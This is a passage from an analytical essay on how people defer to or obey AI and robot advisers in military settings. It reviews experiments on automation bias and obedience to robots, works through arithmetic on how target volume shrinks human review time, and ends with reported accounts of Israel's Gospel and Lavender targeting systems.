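In her first week the analyst checks every answer and finds nearly all of them right. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, a study of how people come to rely on robots, people tend to generalize too far from such experience. A driver who has taken a hand off the wheel without having an accident, for example, starts to behave as if the car could handle every situation. The analyst can make the same mistake, because her first 50 vehicles will include only two of the ambulances on average, and none if they all work in another district.

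A more reliable system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Checking also takes effort, which can seem wasted when the system is usually right. Accepting an answer takes one click, but to check it the analyst has to stop the video, find an earlier pass over the same road and compare shapes. If this takes five minutes, she will spend about two hours for each mistake she catches. She may reasonably decide to check less, but she risks cutting back further than the system's accuracy and the importance of the task justify, which Kahn and colleagues call cognitive offloading.

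People can also defer more when they see the machine's answer before they have looked for themselves. If the label "rocket launcher" is already on the screen when a soldier first looks at a truck, she starts from that answer and needs a reason to abandon it. Psychologists call this anchoring. A long shape under a tarpaulin then looks to her like a launch tube, although without the label she might have thought of pipes or ladders.

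Fear of blame can have the same effect because, as Simpson suggests, an officer can defend following an authorised system but has to explain overriding it. The analyst may therefore accept an answer she doubts, even if she weighs the evidence without bias. Fear of blame can also make people more cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An analyst might therefore feel safer overruling a recommendation to strike than one to hold fire.

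There is less evidence for anchoring and blame, at least in military tasks, than for the effect of a good record. The main experiments with simulated military decisions test neither anchoring nor blame, because participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice and nobody held them responsible for the result.

### Random advice about whether to kill

The strongest evidence of deference comes from an experiment in which the AI adviser had no information about the right answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and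 rate their confidence in their answer.

A robot then agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. The participant identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Beforehand, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do. The robot had also told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. During the task, participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

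| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% of cases | 97.8% of cases |
| Fired or withdrew contrary to their first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% of cases | 66.7% of cases |
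| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These are percentages of decisions. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports them as "about two-thirds of people", but one participant could follow the robot in some trials and ignore it in others.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, participants changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1 percent with a box that showed its answers as text. This result suggests that military software, which usually has no face or voice, does not need one to be persuasive.

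Participants deferred to the robot mainly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. When the robot's answer matched theirs, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although the match was no evidence that they were right. In a headquarters, this unwarranted confidence could be harder to notice than a change of mind, because no disagreement would prompt an officer to recheck a wrong answer.

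People can have good reason to defer to a machine, as the analyst with the 95 percent system does. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If those ratings had been accurate, following the robot would have made sense. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability with little to go on except its claim that it could process such images.

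Participants also could not look at the marked photographs again. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when they cannot check the machine's advice than of automation bias in the strict sense, which means following the machine despite available evidence against it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. But an officer who cannot open the intercepts behind a confidence score is in a similar position to the participants.

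### Why people also reject good advice

Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more distrustful of a system after it failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. If the analyst sees the system label an ambulance as a missile launcher, she may discount its next 50 answers, although 47 or 48 of them will probably be right. Horowitz and Kahn also review work by Chong and colleagues, who found that people confident in their own ability could reject a machine's input unfairly, while people with little confidence relied on it more.

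People seem especially reluctant to accept a machine's moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, reports that participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who complied gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die. The advice may still have influenced them, since people can adopt a suggestion and then sincerely defend it as their own view.

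Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who tends to defer to machine advice and who tends to reject it. Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, and could change their answer after seeing a recommendation. The researchers also measured each person's background in AI with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience.

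Reliance on AI advice rose with participants' background in AI and then fell. The estimated chance that a participant changed their answer after receiving the advice was 20 percent at the lowest level of background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

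The curve is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears. It counts every change of answer, whether to a correct or an incorrect one, but changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong. Three-quarters of the participants also scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, where the highest scores were near 0.9, so the estimate for people with the most background depends on relatively few participants. A further analysis supports the idea that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of good decisions about whether to follow the AI rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

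### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The researchers had two competing hypotheses about automation bias. Cadets might be more prone to it than civilians because they expect fast battles and may lack technical knowledge, or less prone because they study AI and decisions with grave consequences. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

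Participants identified each aircraft from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned whether their answers were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The aircraft's features were partly hidden or, in the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

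After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was correct. Participants in the ninth condition, the control, received no advice and could not change their answer.

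The comparison group was 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Both groups had an average age of about 22.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the comparison of treatments | 6.5% | 11.6% |
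| After advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| After advice from an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues report two different sets of switching rates without explaining why. In both, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. The groups differed most clearly in their response to wrong AI advice, which cadets followed less than half as often as civilians did. Cadets did not reject correct advice significantly less often, so the experiment does not support the hypothesis that they would show less algorithm aversion.

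The figures for rejected advice may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of all rounds, which would give roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. Because a participant counts as following the advice only if she switched to it, a cadet who was right all along may appear in the table as someone who rejected correct advice. If so, real aversion was much rarer than 44 percent, and the experiment cannot establish that it was more common than automation bias.

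The difference in automation bias does not depend on this count. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The estimated chance of following the advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Even the civilians usually kept their own answer, which is evidence against the idea that people inevitably defer to machines.

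These rates are lower than those in the robot experiments, in which people changed their minds in about two-thirds of disagreements. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. When trials in which the robot agreed are included, participants changed their identification in about 30 percent of trials in the first robot experiment and 35 percent in the second, compared with 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets in the aircraft summary. The task may explain the rest, because participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the visible features with a guide, while those in the robot experiments had only their memory.

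Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably made them more resistant, but say they cannot prove it. They did not compare cadets before and after a course, or trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets and civilians also differed in other ways. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. They took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the regression, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. It should have had some effect if lessons about AI were the main cause, although the measure is rough. Something else about West Point, such as how it selects cadets or teaches them to make decisions, could be responsible.

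The sample also has limits. The survey invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 44.6 percent completed it, for a small amount of course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants, older officers and conscripts might respond differently.

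The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence. A tested system usually does deserve more trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An army that overstates how well it has tested a system could therefore mislead its most conscientious officers, who rely on what they are told about testing.

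### What officers say they trust

Senior officers also claim to be selective. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of imaginary cases to estimate how much each feature changes respondents' ratings. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the U.S. Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he says the sample was nearly 100 officers and does not represent the U.S. military as a whole.

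Harm to civilians had the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused two or fewer. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared human and machine control. Officers also trusted the technology more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and trusted it more when it contributed a great deal to the mission.

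It made no clear difference whether the system operated on land, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. The second finding counts against the view that competition will make soldiers more willing to follow machines, but does not refute it. Competition can lead an armed force to buy a system and require its use even if officers trust it no more than before.

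Younger people may demand less of AI before they trust it. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to his Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. But Lushenko cites *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024), which also examined cadets' trust, as evidence that military personnel do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

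These surveys measure opinions about a technology, so they are only indirect evidence of how people treat its advice. Before rating the system, the war-college officers learned how many civilians it would kill. An officer reviewing a recommendation has at best an estimate of that number, often from the system that made the recommendation. She may believe that civilian deaths should reduce trust in the system, but that belief will not help her detect a wrong estimate.

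### Combat, fatigue and months of use

Lushenko acknowledges that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The robot and aircraft tasks do not either, though the aircraft task had short time limits. Tired people would probably defer more, because checking takes effort. The effect of fear is harder to predict. It could make a crew quicker to accept the machine's answer, or it could make them see an attack when the machine indicates otherwise, as reportedly happened on the *Vincennes*.

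Months of use could also change behaviour in ways that a survey with a median length of 12 minutes cannot measure. About half of the advice in the experiments was wrong. Systems that armies keep using should be wrong much less often, and someone who saw ten answers from a system that is right 95 percent of the time would probably see no mistakes. If Lyell and Coiera's review applies to soldiers, such a record would make them less likely than the cadets to catch a mistake when one came. But long use also gives people more chances to see failures and hear about them from others. Lushenko cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined as users saw errors and poor performance. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same unit for months and record what its members do when the system is wrong.

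Kahn and colleagues point out that the aircraft experiment also did not measure errors of omission. Participants always had to identify an aircraft, so they could not overlook one that the system had failed to flag. An analyst responsible for 1,000 vehicles will probably look first at those the system flags and may never look at some of the others.

The participants in all these studies were free to ignore the advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, and a cadet who is good at spotting wrong advice might then follow it anyway.

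## How people respond when a machine gives the order

A soldier who follows a machine's advice acts on her own belief, even if the machine changed it, whereas a soldier who obeys a machine's order may still believe the order is wrong. For example, a sergeant watching a truck through a drone's camera takes advice if the system labels the truck a rocket launcher and she fires because she now thinks it is one. She obeys an order if the system tells her to fire and she does so while still thinking the truck is an ambulance. Complying with a request lies between these cases. The system might ask her to watch the road for another hour when she would rather sleep, and she might agree because she has no strong objection.

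Evidence that people take advice does not show that they would obey an order they disagreed with. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. Thirty changed their answer when the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. They may have found each argument convincing in turn, or they may have thought the researchers expected them to respond to the advice. Either way, nobody had ordered them to change their answers, and they could have kept them without penalty.

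People can also rely on a machine without accepting that it has any right to direct them. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) point out in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* that users may treat AI as a tool that makes recommendations, and feel no obligation towards it. To measure whether people obey a machine against their own judgment, researchers would have to record what a person thinks, give an instruction that conflicts with it, and check that the person has not changed their mind. Existing experiments on machines that give orders rarely do all three.

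### Dull work under a robot supervisor

Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked people to rename computer files, an extremely boring task, and told them twice that they could quit at any time. When participants wanted to stop, a supervisor urged them to continue. The session ended after 80 minutes or five objections. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86 percent of participants obeyed a human supervisor in a lab coat, and 46 percent obeyed Nao, a small humanoid robot.

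Participants were told that the robot had advanced artificial intelligence, but a researcher in the next room controlled its words and gestures. The Manitoba team noted that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual. They may also see a person, rather than the robot, as the real authority.

*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in Poland, with 63 percent of participants obeying a humanoid robot and 75 percent obeying a human. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. If soldiers did the same, an army that let machines direct them would lose some of the speed it hoped to gain.

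In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) tested 91 cadets at the U.S. Air Force Academy and 60 civilians on a military task. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in radar images and could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, a coach urged them to keep practising, more insistently each time. The fifth request ended the session. The researchers measured how long participants continued after first asking to move on.

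| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

Unlike the Polish participants, people with a robot coach were as accurate as those with a human coach. The cadets lived under a strict chain of command, but on average they continued no longer for the robots than the civilians did. Haring and colleagues conclude that military personnel probably comply with a robot no more than civilians do, although they did not test the difference between the groups statistically.

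The human coach's seniority may help explain this result. She was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were first-year cadets. A habit of obeying seniors would apply to her but not to a robot with no place in the hierarchy. The experimenter had only introduced the robot as a coach, but an army could give a machine a place in the hierarchy by ordering soldiers to follow it.

It is also unclear how much the robots contributed to the extra ten minutes or so, because no group practised without a coach. More practice might have helped participants on the test, so they had little reason to think the request was wrong.

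### Electric shocks and a costly rule

The best-known experiments on obedience gave participants a strong reason to refuse. In the 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for making mistakes. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. According to The Psychologist, in one version 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level, two steps beyond a button labelled "Danger: severe shock".

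In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in the experimenter's place. For ethical reasons, they used only ten buttons, up to a supposed 150 volts. The news service Science in Poland reports that 90 percent of participants pressed all ten, whether a robot or a professor gave the instructions. Each group had 20 people, so two in each refused to continue. With the robot, both stopped at the eighth button; with the professor, one stopped at the seventh and the other at the ninth.

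The result shows that people will do something they believe hurts someone else because a robot tells them to. It is weaker evidence that robots have as much authority as humans. Almost everyone obeyed the professor, which left little room for higher obedience, and with only 20 people in each group, a real difference of about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

The victim's distance also affects obedience. Doliński and his colleagues varied who was in the room with the participant, with 40 people in each of four conditions. Participants were more obedient when the experimenter was present and less obedient when the learner was. In war, the people whom an order harms may be kilometres away. The machine's physical presence seems to matter less, since Haring and colleagues found only a small difference between a coach in the room and one on video.

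Suri and colleagues tested whether people would follow an AI system's rule when they had no practical reason to. Each of their 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. Waiting took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

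About half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 64.3 percent of them followed it. The others learned that another user of the survey platform had chosen it, and 63.9 percent followed it. The similarity is surprising because participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to other users, with average ratings of 3.9 and 5.7 on an 11-point scale.

However, the researchers had written the rule themselves. They asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose the rule, and it agreed 45 times. They then presented the rule in their own instructions. In the earlier studies that Suri and colleagues cite, about 51 to 65 percent of people followed similar rules from an experimenter. Participants may therefore have followed the rule simply because it was part of an experiment, whoever had chosen it. Soldiers might similarly follow a machine's instruction when it appears in official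 software next to their officers' orders.

### Orders to engage a target

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the situation in which a machine tells a soldier to fire. The U.S. Army wanted a new armoured vehicle that could operate with a crew of two instead of four. The researchers, at the University of Virginia, wanted to know how the remaining crew would perform if a robot or a computer voice replaced a human teammate. Their pilot study, done for a class project, had 14 participants: five ordinary students, five students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps and four active-duty soldiers.

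Each participant viewed 54 PowerPoint scenes on a tablet computer, showing fictional enemies such as armed robots, a single drone or a swarm of drones. Participants heard a directive and had 20 seconds to respond, using a mouse to fire. A person gave the directives for one block of scenes, a Nao robot for another and an automated computer voice for a third. The order of the blocks varied between participants. The robot's eyes also turned red or green to signal whether to engage. The researchers warned everyone that the directives might be wrong and told them to use their own judgment.

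This design could have tested whether participants followed directives or their own judgment, but Camacho and colleagues report accuracy rather than how often participants followed wrong directives. Participants identified the enemy correctly in 98 to 100 percent of scenes and decided correctly whether to engage in 93 to 97 percent. They made roughly one wrong decision about engaging in each block of 18 scenes.

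How reassuring that result is depends on how many directives were wrong, which Camacho and colleagues do not report. If nine of the 18 directives in a block were wrong, a participant who made one mistake resisted almost all of them, but if only one was wrong, she may have obeyed the only bad order she received.

The soldiers and officer trainees waited for the full command before they fired. The ordinary students ignored the directives and engaged as they saw fit, except for one who listened to a full command when uncertain. Although the soldiers paid more attention to the orders, they made slightly better decisions, scoring an average of 17.3 out of 18 compared with 16.8 for the ordinary students. The sample was small, so this only hints that soldiers can listen closely to orders and still reject bad ones.

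One scene, involving a heavy machine gun and an enemy within 1,000 metres of friendly troops, suggests how training might help. The technology told participants to engage, but those with training recognised that they should not, because they might hit their own side. Camacho and colleagues explain that a machine might go by the weapon's maximum range, while a trained person would know its effective range and understand the danger.

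The soldiers also made the most worrying mistakes. All four said they had recognised when not to shoot, yet some fired anyway. One correctly identified an enemy soldier but fired even though the enemy was unarmed. The soldiers may have been obeying orders against their own judgment, or they may have clicked out of haste or habit after many scenes in which firing was correct. Camacho and colleagues do not say whether the directives in these scenes were to fire, or whether a person or a machine gave them. Researchers could test this by showing soldiers the same scene with an order to fire, with an order to hold fire and with no order.

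The study provides little evidence on whether people obey a machine differently from a human. The soldiers preferred instructions from a human, and participants found the computer voice the most frustrating. They also rated their situational awareness lower with the computer voice than with the robot (15.6 versus 17.9, on a scale with a maximum of 63). The robot's body probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants never looked at it after the task began. Other comparisons are unusable. The robot has the lowest workload score in the abstract but the highest in part of the results section. The software also mixed up the response times, so the researchers could not compare them between scenes.

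### Feeling less responsible

Milgram explained obedience as an "agentic shift", in which people transfer responsibility for their actions to whoever gives the orders. If he was right, a soldier might find it easier to kill on a machine's instruction because she would feel that the decision was the machine's. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of a book by the researcher Emilie Caspar, says most psychologists never took the theory seriously because Milgram had no independent evidence that his participants had shifted responsibility, and because the theory could not explain why others in the same situation refused.

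Researchers have since looked for a related change in the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their consequences. Asking people directly is unreliable because they tend to give answers that flatter them. An indirect method relies on how people perceive time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moves their finger.

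Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used this method with civilians and military personnel in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. Participants could earn money by giving another person a real, painful electric shock. In some trials they decided for themselves, and in others an experimenter told them what to do. Civilian students judged the delay to be longer when they acted under orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Senior cadets showed the same difference, but junior cadets and privates did not.

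Caspar and colleagues conclude that junior cadets have a reduced sense of agency even when they choose freely. Their method cannot fully establish this, because they compared each estimate with the same person's average. Someone who felt equally in charge under orders and when choosing freely would score near their average in both conditions, whether that feeling was strong or weak. Brain recordings provide some separate evidence of a reduced sense of agency in privates, whose electrical response to the tone was weaker than that of senior cadets in both conditions.

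If Caspar and colleagues are right, getting orders from a machine might make little difference to privates, who would receive most of those orders, because they would already feel like instruments of somebody else's decision. The senior cadets' results suggest that training people to accept responsibility could prevent this, but the researchers compared different groups rather than following the same cadets over time.

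In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided, with support from an AI system, whether to attack when enemies were present and there was a risk of collateral damage. Cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with AI, whether the system was aggressive or cautious. But in morally difficult cases, an indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency. A cadet might therefore say that the machine shared the responsibility while still experiencing the attack as her own act. The AI supported the cadets' decisions rather than giving them orders, so a stronger effect is possible when a machine commands.

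In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that people felt less agency when they saw a robot as having intentions of its own. An assistant that speaks in the first person might therefore weaken a soldier's sense of agency more than a route marked on a map would, though the experiment did not test military software.

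People at both ends of a chain of command could also fail to feel responsible for an order. *Only giving orders?*, a study of people who give or receive commands, raises this possibility for human commanders. The person who gives the order may not feel responsible because she does not carry it out, and the person who carries it out may not because she did not choose it. A machine could make this more likely, because a battalion commander who tells squads to follow their displays chooses neither the target nor the moment to fire.

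An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes. But other people may not accept that excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that participants held a human-robot team about as responsible as a team of two humans. A soldier who knows this has a reason to stay careful, even if she feels the decision was not really hers.

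### From the laboratory to a unit at war

In all of these obedience experiments, researchers had put the machine in charge. Participants may have kept renaming files or pressing buttons because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Haring and colleagues describe their robots' authority as delegated by the experimenter. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people accept machines as authorities in their own right.

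But armies would also delegate authority to machines, and for the minotaur argument to hold, it is enough that soldiers obey a machine because their commander told them to. Whether the machine also has authority of its own becomes important when it gives an order the commander would not want. Researchers could test this by having a robot give an instruction that conflicts with the experimenter's known wishes. If people still obeyed, the machine would have some authority of its own.

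Military discipline could make obedience more common than in the laboratory, because a soldier who disobeys may face punishment and the anger of her comrades, while participants could leave at any time. But soldiers also have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, and those who have learned to recognise them may refuse more often than a student would.

The risks in the laboratory also differed from those in combat. Participants gave up an hour of their time or $1.20, or believed that they were hurting someone else, but none had to risk their own lives. If a display tells a soldier to run across a street under fire, she might refuse, or she might be so frightened that she welcomes any clear instruction.

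Training soldiers to refuse orders helps only if they can tell that something is wrong. An order to shoot a prisoner is plainly unlawful, but a set of coordinates does not show whether the building there is a school, as it was in Minab. The trained participants in Camacho and colleagues' study could reject the order to use the machine gun because they knew friendly troops were nearby. They also had 20 seconds to decide and only one decision to make at a time.

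## How speed and volume reduce human review

Participants in the obedience experiments faced one decision at a time, but an officer who reviews targets usually faces a queue. An AI system can lengthen that queue within hours, while an armed force needs much longer to train more reviewers. If the officer's superiors also judge her by how many targets she clears, she has a reason to check each one less, even if she doesn't much trust the system. Volume can therefore weaken human control without automation bias, though it also makes that bias more likely.

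### The arithmetic of a queue

The average time a team can spend on each target depends on three numbers:

Review time per item = reviewers × hours ÷ items

Suppose ten reviewers each work 12 hours a day, which gives the team 120 hours. If analysts propose 40 targets a day, the team can spend three hours on each. If a new AI system raises the number to 400, the time falls to 18 minutes, and at 4,000 it falls to 108 seconds. To keep spending three hours on each of 4,000 targets, the armed force would need 1,000 reviewers.

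Adding reviewers might not be enough to keep up with the targets an AI system recommends. If confirming a target takes fresh drone footage and the unit has only two drones, the extra reviewers will still have to wait for a drone.

Shorter reviews do harm when some of the proposed targets are wrong and a longer check would have revealed it:

Errors passed = items × error rate × (1 − share caught)

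In the invented figures below, one proposed target in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch fewer of the mistakes as their time runs short.

| Targets a day | Time for each | Wrong targets | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 hours | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 400 | 18 minutes | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 4,000 | 108 seconds | 400 | 10% | 360 |

The number of targets rises a hundredfold, but the number of wrong approvals rises 360-fold, because the reviewers also become worse at finding mistakes.

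A more accurate system only partly offsets the effect of higher volume. If only 2 percent of the 4,000 daily targets are wrong, reviewers who catch a tenth of the 80 mistakes still approve 72. That is 1.8 percent of all proposals, compared with 2.5 percent when the team had three hours for each target. A commander who looks only at the percentage will see an improvement, although the force now approves 72 wrong targets a day instead of one.

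### When the deadline comes from outside

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation sets the deadline, and induced when superiors press people to keep up with the speed of an AI system although nothing outside the headquarters requires it.

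Time is inherently scarce in nuclear early warning. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, officers have to detect the launch and decide whether it is real, and leaders have to decide how to respond. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process sensor data faster and with fewer errors, which would give leaders more time to decide.

Amoroso and colleagues reply that this expectation leaves out the time people need to check the AI system's alert. Suppose a missile will land 25 minutes after launch, and officers using older equipment need six minutes to detect and confirm it, which leaves leaders 19 minutes. A new AI system raises the alert after one minute. If officers can confirm the alert in three minutes, leaders have 21 minutes, two more than with the older equipment. If confirmation takes eight minutes, leaders have 16, three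 fewer than with the older equipment.

Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why checking an alert could be slow. A system's average accuracy does not show whether a particular alert is right. Officers also cannot assume that an alert is even plausible, because researchers who deliberately try to fool AI systems have found that they can make mistakes no human observer would make. And officers may want to know why the system raised the alert, which is hard to find out because much of its processing is opaque.

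High accuracy is less reassuring in nuclear missile warning than in most tasks because real attacks are so rare. A system that scans the sky once a minute and raises a false alarm only once in a million scans would still produce a false alarm about every two years. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so officers would have good reason to doubt every alert, however well the system had performed in tests. They could not save time by acting on an alert without checking it, because a false alert might lead to an unjustified nuclear strike.

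The system could still be beneficial, since Amoroso and colleagues say only that the time spent on checking "may offset" the time saved, and they have no measurements of either. The result would also depend on the system's task. If it only helped officers examine alerts that other sensors had raised, it would add no false alarms and might speed up the check, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real attack.

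### When superiors set the pace: Gospel and Lavender

Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The two main systems reported are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which marks buildings and other structures that the military says militants use, and Lavender, which marks people. Most of what outsiders know about how officers reviewed the output comes from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which cite anonymous military sources.

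+972 Magazine's investigation of Gospel, *'A mass assassination factory'*, appeared in November 2023. Amoroso and colleagues write that, according to the investigation, automation raised the production of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. They attribute this figure to undisclosed sources, but Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, also gave it on the record.

A hundred targets a day is 730 times as many as 50 a year. If the number of reviewers and their hours had stayed the same, a review that used to take an hour would have had to take about five seconds. The military could assign more people to the work in wartime, and nobody has published how many reviewers it had, so the real fall in review time is unknown. But an anonymous source said there was no time to "delve deep into the target", compared the work to a factory, and said that superiors judged staff by how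 many targets they generated.

Rewarding reviewers for the number of targets they approve encourages approval more than accuracy. A reviewer who spends two hours finding a mistake ends up with one fewer target in her total. Her superiors can count approved targets at the end of every shift, but they may never learn that one was wrong, because someone would have to investigate the site after the bombing.

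+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) made the system of that name public, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

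Ten officers working ten hours a day would need just over two days to check 37,000 people at 20 seconds per person, and about a year at an hour per person.

The officers also described how the short check became standard. Before the war, approving a strike on one person in his home required lengthy cross-checking, which was manageable because the list contained only a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, the military decided that every member of Hamas's armed wing was a target. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved the system for general use. From then on, according to the sources, when Lavender marked someone as a militant, officers "were essentially asked to treat that as an order" and were not required to look at the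 underlying intelligence.

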